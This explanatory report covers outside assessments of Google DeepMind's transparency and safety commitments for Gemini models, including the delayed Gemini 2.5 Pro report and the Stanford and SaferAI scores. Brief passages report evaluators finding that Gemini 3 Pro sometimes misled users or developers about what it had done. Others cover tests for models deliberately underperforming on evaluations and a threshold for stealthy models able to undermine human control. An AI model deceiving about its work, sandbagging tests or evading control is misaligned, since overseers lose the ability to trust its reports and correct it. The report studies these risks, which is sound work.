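# Outside assessments of Google DeepMind's transparency and safety practices for Gemini

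## What Google publishes about Gemini's safety, and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models, built by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, that power the company's chatbot and many of its other products. Google decides most of what outsiders learn about the models' safety, including which tests it reports, in how much detail, and when. Outside groups assess Google's transparency and safety practices in different ways. Stanford researchers lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much a company discloses, while the nonprofit SaferAI scores written safety commitments. Much of their evidence comes from documents that Google wrote. In 2025 Google was late in publishing one of those documents, the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led to a dispute over how much discretion the company's promises leave it.

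### Model cards and the Frontier Safety Framework

The most basic of the documents is the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. Some companies call it a system card. Model cards have no fixed length or required contents, so a developer can follow the custom of publishing one while disclosing very little.

The tests at issue in 2025 are part of Google's policy on severe risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth published version of that policy; the first came out on 17 May 2024. It centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model, without added safeguards, could raise the risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The CCLs cover help with chemical, biological, radiological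 or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark a lower degree of danger.

Before Google first releases a frontier model (one of its most capable) outside the company, its staff run "early warning evaluations". Each CCL has an alert threshold slightly below it. If a model crosses the threshold, Google's experts, with outsiders "as needed", look more closely at how near it is to the CCL. If the model has reached the CCL, the policy calls for safeguards and a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google defines the CCLs and runs most of the tests, and an internal body decides whether the release can go ahead.

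The cyber tests on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship model of late 2025, are an example. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model tried 12 hard hacking challenges of the kind a professional might face, such as writing an attack for a known software flaw. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each, and one success counted as a solution. It solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. The model completed none, so Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Outsiders can follow and dispute that reasoning only after Google publishes the report.

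### What Google promised in Seoul

The framework governs testing, but on publication outsiders have relied mostly on voluntary pledges, especially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. A government press release lists the main promises of the 16 companies that had agreed by then. Each would publish a safety framework, state which risks it would find intolerable, and in extreme cases hold back a model whose risks it could not contain.

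Two of the commitments are relevant to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In commitment I, a company agrees to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, such as those by independent evaluators or its home government. In commitment VIII, it agrees to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of its models.

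A separate clause covers public transparency about how the company carries this out. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes its exception, which lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should still share the withheld details with its home government, which for Google is the United States.

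Google had made similar promises before. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. These reports were to include its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In October 2023, it signed up to a G7 code of conduct that also covers public reporting.

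### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It advertised the model as its most capable yet and as the leader on common benchmarks. Within days it had opened the model to all users of the free Gemini service, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. It announced the change in a post on X about getting the model into more people's hands "asap".

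On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through internal tests before release, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, explained the wait to TechCrunch, saying that an experimental release is a limited one that lets Google gather feedback and improve the model, and that the model card follows when the product properly launches. A week after the spokesperson's statement, Google had still not published the card. Google also did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had received earlier generations of Gemini.

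The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when Google was calling the model a "preview". Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight. The card had only a short passage on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that the gaps suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release, and perhaps still hadn't. Bankston also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google had completed the tests but had a new policy of holding back the results until the model reached all its users.

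On 28 April, 34 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Google updated the model card with a 17-page document that set out specific evaluations. The document reported significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and it referred to "third-party external testers" without naming any. Google's later report on Gemini 3 Pro listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the two models that first reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks.

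A longer technical report followed in late June, again without the testers' names. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK, the British arm of a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, had organised it. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with dates. (Nolan and TIME both place the Seoul summit in February 2024. It took place in May.)

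Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that the testers included UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March.

### Did Google break its commitments?

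The case against Google on commitment I is weaker than the headlines suggested. The commitment requires Google to assess risks before deployment but not to publish the assessment, and the late report does not prove that testing was late. Google says it tested the model internally before release, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. The wording also did not require Google to give UK AISI early access. External evaluations count "as appropriate", which leaves the judgement to the company, and Britain is not Google's home government. Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sets out the campaign's case, alleges only that Google broke the spirit of commitment I.

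Still, UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public did, so it could not influence the decision to release the model. Google's statement that the checks it makes "as part of our development process" include UK AISI's is therefore misleading about the March release, even if the institute's work informed later versions. TIME gives no dates for the other three testers.

Google's record on Commitment VIII is harder to defend. PauseAI alleges an explicit violation, because Google would not state whether governments had tested the model even when reporters asked. The clause has no deadline and does not require names, and its phrase "if at all" would let a company comply by saying that no outsiders took part. But it does require an explanation, and for five months Google gave none about governments. The April document mentions only "third-party external testers", which could refer to almost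 any outside group. The missing deadline and Google's eventual answer in August are a weak defence, because the answer came in an email to a magazine that was about to report on an open letter, and one sentence in the original card would have been enough.

The general promise of public reporting falls somewhere between these. Google eventually published most of what the Seoul and White House pledges describe, and neither pledge, as Fortune quotes them, sets a date. But most people would take a promise to report on a model to mean a report by the time they can use the model, or soon after. If Google meant something looser, it could have said so when it signed. Some delay might be reasonable, because requiring same-day publication could push safety staff to rush their evaluations. A fixed limit of a few weeks would avoid that problem and still give outsiders something to hold the company to.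 The letter's signatories asked for a set timeline of this sort.

### Does "experimental" postpone the duty?

By the time Doshi spoke to TechCrunch, any user of the free service could try Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Doshi's argument does not fit this release. It would be a good argument for a limited release, in which a few hundred trusted testers try a model under supervision. The public has little need of a model card at that stage, and the feedback may change the model before anyone else sees it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do the same harm whether or not Google called it "experimental", and the parliamentarians made the same point when they wrote that the word does not absolve Google of its obligations.

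Google's later definitions support them. The 2026 version of the framework defines an external deployment as any release to people outside Google. The company may skip the full capability assessment only for low-risk deployments, which it defines as small, private releases to particular groups. An earlier version was in force in March 2025, but under the 2026 definitions the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as a full external deployment. The rule concerns testing, not publication, but it weakens the idea that a release to the public can be something less than deployment.

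The Seoul commitments do not define deployment, set a deadline for reports or specify a minimum level of detail. They also leave unclear whether a company must explain the role of outside testers for each model or can do so once, in general terms, for all its products. No body is responsible for ruling on complaints. PauseAI acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary and that no jurisdiction enforces them, which is part of why its director, Joseph Miller, wants "real regulation" in their place.

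Other companies did as badly as Google or worse that year. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and took 22 days to publish a safety report, as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing on its safety when the letter came out in August. Miller told TIME that PauseAI had singled out Google because it was nearby.

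### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google launched its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, and this time published the framework report alongside it. The report gave a result for every CCL, and Google judged that the model had reached none of them. Google also included unfavourable results from outside evaluators, who found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", meaning that it would sometimes mislead a user or developer about what it had done. Google's staff replied that the model was too poor at stealth, and too unaware of its own situation, for this to cause severe real-world harm.

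Two weaknesses remained. The outside testers evaluated a "similar earlier version" of the model, so readers depend on Google's assurance that the final version was not materially more capable. The report also identifies nearly all the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". The exception is Panoplia Laboratories, which used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. A reader of thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts in Google's account of their work. Three months later, Google named some of the testers in its *Progress Report* (2026). It had given UK AISI "early access" to Gemini 3, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode had assessed the model. That was faster than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Google took five months, and early access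 for UK AISI is an improvement if it meant access before the launch. However, the *Progress Report* does not match the names to the findings, so readers still cannot tell from it which organisation reported the deceptive behaviour.

The Gemini 3 Pro report also shows Google changing its own standard for assessing risk. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google revised its framework in September 2025, and under the new version, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm, Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold. The change may well be sound, since the new method is meant to estimate the harm that would actually follow, while the old one mainly measured what a model can do. But a reader comparing the two results cannot tell how much of the difference is due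 to the revised framework rather than the model.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like its predecessor, exceeded the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but stayed below the CCL, and that safeguards remain in place.

On 30 September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners through the Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described their version as free of the usual guardrails. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process and would widen access after more testing. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to everyone on 13 October, and Google published the model's safety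 report the same day.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six or eight for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It includes assessments against the CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and against the lower TCLs for CBRN weapons and loss of control. Loss of control covers both AI research and misaligned behaviour. Each of the three kinds of misuse has its own section on independent external testing. Google also examined whether a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, a problem that hardly appeared in the 2025 documents. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

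The report was 13 days late counting from the restricted release, but on time counting from the day the public could use the model, which is the date the parliamentarians had asked Google to use. The restricted stage was much closer to what Doshi had described in 2025, a limited trial before the real launch, and the framework allows such small releases. But the framework does not commit Google to the same timing for the next model. Its section on disclosure covers only models that have reached a CCL and pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and even then Google "aims" to share information with governments, not with the public.

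## Stanford's count of what Google discloses about Gemini

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT asked each company the same 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Gemini). The questions covered topics ranging from the model's training data to the number of people who use it. In the latest edition, published in December 2025, Google scored 41 out of 100 for Gemini 2.5.

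### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions, called indicators, to score what a company discloses. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The remaining 36, called "downstream", cover who uses the model, under what rules, and how the company handles misuse and security flaws. Each indicator earns one point or none, so disclosing how much water the training used adds as much to the total as naming the outsiders who tested the model for danger.

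The team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13. Google was one of seven that filled in the report themselves, for which they had four weeks and could ask for two more. The researchers wrote the other six reports from public documents. Many companies had stopped cooperating by then. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's overview page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the Index.)

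Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its provisional scores and the reasons for them, and had a week to make a first reply. It could argue that the scorers had misread an answer, or disclose something new. Many companies then exchanged long emails with the team or met them by video. The average score rose by almost ten points at this stage.

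Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The scores were final by then, Klyman had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's earlier contributions. The Stanford centres behind the Index also have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues disclose all this and say the partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can check much of the scoring in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which gives Google's answers, the scores and the reasons for them.

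Google passed the indicator on risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a company would block, delay or change a release. It described the Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google failed the indicator on the size of its training data. To pass, it had to give the amount of text, images and other material, and a figure rounded to one digit would have been enough. Google answered "We do not disclose this". It had also withheld this figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the 2024 edition.

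### Has Google become less open?

| Edition | Google's model | Google | Mean | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | PaLM 2 | 40 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra API | 47 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 40.7 | 95 |

Google's total rose by seven points and then fell by six, but the scores are not directly comparable from one edition to the next. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators but collected the information differently. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information, while in 2024 the companies submitted reports, in which they disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of Google's gain in 2024 may therefore have come from being asked for the information.

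In 2025 the team changed most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last stages of development. Google's answer named reasoning, coding and several other strengths of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and areas where the model had improved, but did not say which of these Google had trained for. The answer scored zero, though it would very probably have passed in 2024.

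The stricter rules did not force every score down, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 under them. But showing that a particular company has become more secretive requires cases where it answered a question one year and refused the next. Wan and colleagues give examples from OpenAI, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Meta and Mistral, but none from Google. OpenAI, for instance, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

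Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, mentions Google's late Gemini 2.5 documents among the practices behind the year's score changes. The individual scores give little support for that. Google failed the indicator that requires a company to publish its risk evaluations at the time of release, but the scorers cited missing figures, not the delay. Google passed the matching indicator on capability tests. On this evidence, the six-point fall is not a sign that Google disclosed less about Gemini 2.5 than about its predecessor.

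The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later, so the Index has no score yet for Gemini 3 or Gemini 4.

### What Google discloses and what it withholds

Google earned 8 of the 34 upstream points, 13 of the 30 model points and 20 of the 36 downstream points. The averages were 9.2, 13.8 and 17.8, so Google was close to average in all three categories. The differences are in the smaller areas within them. This table gives the percentage of indicators each company satisfied.

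| Area | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for products and developers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Release | 88 | 63 | 75 | 69 |
| Acceptable use policy | 80 | 60 | 100 | 69 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 71 | 57 | 43 |
| Safeguards in the model | 40 | 80 | 80 | 37 |
| Data acquisition | 33 | 8 | 25 | 31 |
| Risks | 20 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Computing power | 11 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
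| Model information | 0 | 0 | 25 | 38 |
| Usage data | 0 | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Data properties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Google is most open about what customers need to use Gemini: terms of use, version numbers, lists of banned uses, and tools for filtering harmful content. It scored nothing for the properties of its training data, basic information about the model, or usage. Google received some of these zeros despite disclosing part of the information. It described the general design of Gemini 2.5 Pro but not its size, and the indicator requires both. It also said that the Gemini app had over 400 million monthly users and that its products were processing over 480 trillion tokens (fragments of text or other data) a month, but the scorers wanted the usage of each product on a single measure.

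Google passed one of the five indicators on risks, for listing the risks it considers. It had published results for all four areas of its Frontier Safety Framework, but it failed the indicator on risk evaluations because it gave no precise figures for six other kinds of harm, such as hate speech and harassment. It also failed the indicators on outside testers. Google told the researchers that independent groups, including "domain experts and a government body", had tested the model, but it didn't name any of them. Google's answers cite a paper from August 2025, so it was still revising them that month or later, yet the Stanford report doesn't include the four names Google gave TIME that August. Naming the UK AI Security Institute and briefly describing what it tested would probably have earned Google a point under the indicator on work with governments.

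Overall, Google came fifth of the 13 companies. IBM led with 95 points, while Anthropic had 46 and OpenAI 35. But on the ten indicators for risks and for safeguards in the model, Google has only three points, while OpenAI and Anthropic have seven each. Google's overall lead over OpenAI comes from subjects such as data acquisition and release.

Gaps of a few points should not carry much weight in any case. The two scorers at first disagreed on about 11 answers per company, and some of the final decisions are odd. For example, Google got a point for disclosing the protections it recommends to outside developers, although the stated reason is "List of potential suggested mitigations not disclosed". Scores also depend on a company's effort. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. This makes Anthropic's small lead over Google more impressive,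 since Anthropic only commented on a report that the researchers had written.

### Why the largest developers land in the middle

Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggested instead that big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

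That is plausible, though the paper does not test it, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 32 without being a member or writing its own report. The members' scores by topic give the idea some support. They score lower than other companies on how they build their models, where disclosure could help a rival, and slightly higher on downstream matters, where a large company can have its staff write detailed policies. Google and Amazon received the same result on 82 of the 100 indicators.

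Who a company sells to may also partly explain its score. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those businesses take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model, so they have reason to ask how it was made. People using a free chatbot rarely ask what was in the training data. Google serves both kinds of customer, and the public pressure it faced in 2025 was about safety reports, which are a small part of what the researchers count.

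### Google's reasons for withholding information

Google acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and sometimes explained why. It gave more specific reasons than Anthropic, which used one standard sentence about competitive advantage for 27 indicators.

Google argued that disclosing details of its training data would help attackers "poison" a model by slipping corrupted material into the sources it learns from. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of sources, but the total size of the data would be of little use to an attacker, and Google gave no reason for withholding it.

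Google says it withholds computing figures to protect trade secrets. It argues that the amount of computation, combined with the model's size and design, could give competitors "an idea of our proprietary approach" and help bad actors reverse-engineer the system. IBM and Writer published their figures, but this is weak evidence against Google's argument because companies with cheaper models have less to protect. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the makers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

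Google's argument about environmental disclosure is the least convincing. It said that precise and consistent measurement of the energy used in training was "not technically feasible yet" and that the industry had no standard method. The indicators ask only for an estimate, to one significant figure, with an explanation of how the company reached it. Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions from training Llama 4. Google also runs its own chips, so it cannot say that a supplier is withholding the figures, an excuse the scorers accept from companies that rent their computers.

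The EU's AI Act may override some of these objections, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The researchers designed the 2025 indicators to match the EU's template for this summary, and they expect scores on data to rise as a result.

### Disclosure is not safety

A company can earn points by disclosing poor practice. On the indicator for testing before release, a developer earns the point if it states that no outsider tested its model. Google did have outside testers but did not name them, so it received no point. On the indicator for work with governments, one of the researchers' sample answers is "We do not coordinate with any government entities or AI Safety Institutes". A company that truthfully reported this would score higher than Google on that indicator.

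The same rule applies to "safe harbor", a promise not to sue people who probe a model for flaws in good faith. Google could have earned the point by saying plainly that it makes no such promise. Instead, it referred the team to the usage rules of its programme for approved researchers and did not get the point. Google did earn another point this way, by stating that it has no figures on which outside products use Gemini most.

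Giving credit for an honest "no" is a sensible way to measure transparency. Otherwise companies would have good reason to be vague, and the public is better off knowing that a model went untested than not knowing either way. But it means that the score of 41 is not a safety grade.

The Index also does not measure whether a company keeps its commitments. Google earned all three points for accountability, including one for disclosing its commitments to governments, which a company could earn even if it had broken all of them. A low score does not prove that a company is careless, either. Google may test Gemini thoroughly for hate speech without publishing the figures, in which case outsiders cannot check the quality of the tests.

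## SaferAI's scores for Google DeepMind's written safety commitments

SaferAI scores what companies have promised in writing to do about severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The paper's March 2026 version gave Google DeepMind 20%. That score covers version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, which Google replaced with version 3.1 in April 2026. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes an expert panel's letter grades for AI companies, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Google's current score may differ.

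### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI bases its 65 criteria on practices from industries that have managed serious hazards for decades, such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including previously unknown ones. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable signs would show that a model was near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and the checks on whether they work. Governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score, and within each one SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

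A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will" because outsiders cannot hold a company to something it only says it might do. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the paper's appendix gives the quotations and reasoning behind each.

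The researchers read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. They argue that a framework is an ongoing commitment, while a model card records what a company did for one model. The narrower scope also stops large companies from gaining marks simply by publishing more.

The standard is deliberately high for such a young industry, and no company got more than 50% in any dimension.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
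|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Median of 12 companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Google's four marks average 20.25%, which rounds to 20%. It came fifth, behind the three companies above it in the table and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

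Google beat the median in every dimension except governance. With Anthropic's governance score and no other change, it would have scored about 30% overall. Governance scores are also the easiest to raise, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, audits and board committees. Nobody has yet found a good way to measure the risk from a frontier model, and even the best practices on analysis and evaluation combined score only 28%.

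### Where Google gained and lost marks

Google was the only company to cover all four of the risk areas SaferAI looks for, from weapons of mass destruction to automated AI research. This coverage earned it 43% on the criterion for known risks. OpenAI scored higher, at 63%, because it split the risks from autonomous models into finer categories.

Google also did well on security. For each Critical Capability Level (CCL), it recommends a level of protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It takes these levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND and gives reasons for each. Stelling and colleagues gave this 75% as a description of the security needed and 50% as a measurable standard. Only one other company scored above zero on the measurable standard. The credit is a little generous, because Google says in version 3.1 that it follows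 RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures RAND lists. Google can also accept a lower level if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

Google's lowest marks in analysis and evaluation concern its risk tolerance, for which it received 10%. It defines a CCL by the risk of "severe harm" but did not define severe harm in the version SaferAI scored. OpenAI defines it as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For deliberate misuse, xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company says how likely such an event would have to be before it refused to go ahead, so their definitions are also incomplete, but an outsider can tell what kind of event they mean. The Future of Life Institute found that Google had still not described its categories of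 harm in any detail in version 3.1.

Version 3.0 had no test of acceptable risk for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google called its Critical Capability Levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Version 3.1 partly fills this gap by setting a Tracked Capability Level for models that know enough about their situation, and are stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. Google will accept the risk from such a model if safeguards have reduced it to "an acceptable level", or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The first condition is circular, but Google now has to make a judgement that version 3.0 did not require.

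On governance, Google scored zero for an executive risk officer and for a management risk committee, 10% each for internal and external audit, and no more than 10% for oversight by a board committee. Few companies do well on these criteria, but each criterion has at least one good example. At OpenAI, a board committee can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and release decisions, and G42 promises annual external audits.

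Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but names no office or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the update overall but calls this section thin. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which Google body can stop a release without executives' agreement, and found no audit function or board-level risk committee in the text.

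Some of SaferAI's marks are hard to understand. Google got the highest mark of any company, 75%, for monitoring whether its safeguards keep working. SaferAI based that mark on a sentence in which Google says that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Elsewhere in the paper, Stelling and colleagues cite the same phrase as an example of Google's reliance on discretionary language.

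### How the wording changed

Google revised its framework while SaferAI was assessing it, so the researchers compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 and concluded that several promises had become vaguer. This table also includes the April 2026 text.

| Subject | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a safety case | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |
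| Threshold for faster AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One, without them | One, without them |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0 |
| Other companies' models | No provision | Can count in favour of a release | Can count in favour of a release |

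Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. The two descriptions can both be true, since a threshold based on expected harm may pick out dangerous models better than a list of laboratory skills and still be harder for an outsider to check. But that does not explain why Google dropped the "2x" example or the names of the councils. It could easily have kept both, and readers would have known what counted as acceleration and who was responsible.

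A more important provision lets Google consider, when deciding whether the remaining risk from a release is acceptable, whether a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. For a single release this is reasonable, since a well-guarded model adds little danger if a poorly guarded one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic and Meta as well. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's opposing point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors take fewer precautions.

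### The commitment to pause

In Seoul, Google agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. To assess this, SaferAI scores whether a company clearly commits to halting development until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got the highest score, 50%. Google was among the eight companies with 25% or less.

The Future of Life Institute lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Its recommendations to Google include reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments".

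In version 3.1, Google still promises not to release a model that has reached a CCL until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. The conditions for continuing to develop the model are much looser. Google requires adequate security for the weights but not safeguards against misuse, and it can meet the security requirement by reaching the recommended level, matching other developers, or deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The sections on accepting and reducing risk contain no promise to pause development if security falls short.

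There is a reasonable case for this when the risk is weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, so if the weights are secure, most of the danger begins with the release. The case is weaker for models that can automate AI research, because they could do harm while only Google's own staff are using them. Google partly addresses this by requiring the same review before "high-risk" internal uses of such models, but it could still keep training a more capable successor before finishing safeguards for the current model.

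In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, Anthropic removed its own promise to pause unilaterally, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not reflect the change. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a long explanation of its reasons, and contrast this with the changes Google and xAI made to their frameworks.

### Why Google's score fell after 2024

Google scored higher in SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, than it has since, but the scores are not comparable. The first edition covered everything a company had made public, including research papers and system cards, and Google publishes a good deal of safety research. Later editions excluded research papers and system cards.

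Google's framework was at version 1.0 when SaferAI published the first edition of its ratings. By the next edition, in July 2025, version 2.0 was in force and Google scored 20%, the same as it later scored for version 3.0. Google lost marks on several criteria because version 3.0 was worded more vaguely, but either the losses were too small to lower the total or gains elsewhere offset them. The evidence that Google weakened its promises therefore comes from comparing the texts, because the overall score does not show the change.

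### Is Meta level with Google?

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google, but other rankings put Google ahead. On AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind had 21% and Meta had 5% in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's panel also grades Google well above Meta overall.

Meta's one-point lead over Google means very little. The two companies have the same total across identification, analysis and treatment, so the lead comes entirely from governance, where both scored badly. The paper is also inconsistent by a point, giving Google 11% for governance in its main table and 12% in its discussion.

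Meta scored level with Google. Meta describes specific catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as an AI breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and sets out how each might happen. It got 75% for describing the outcomes it will not accept, compared with Google's 10%. Google did better on safeguards, where Meta gave little detail.

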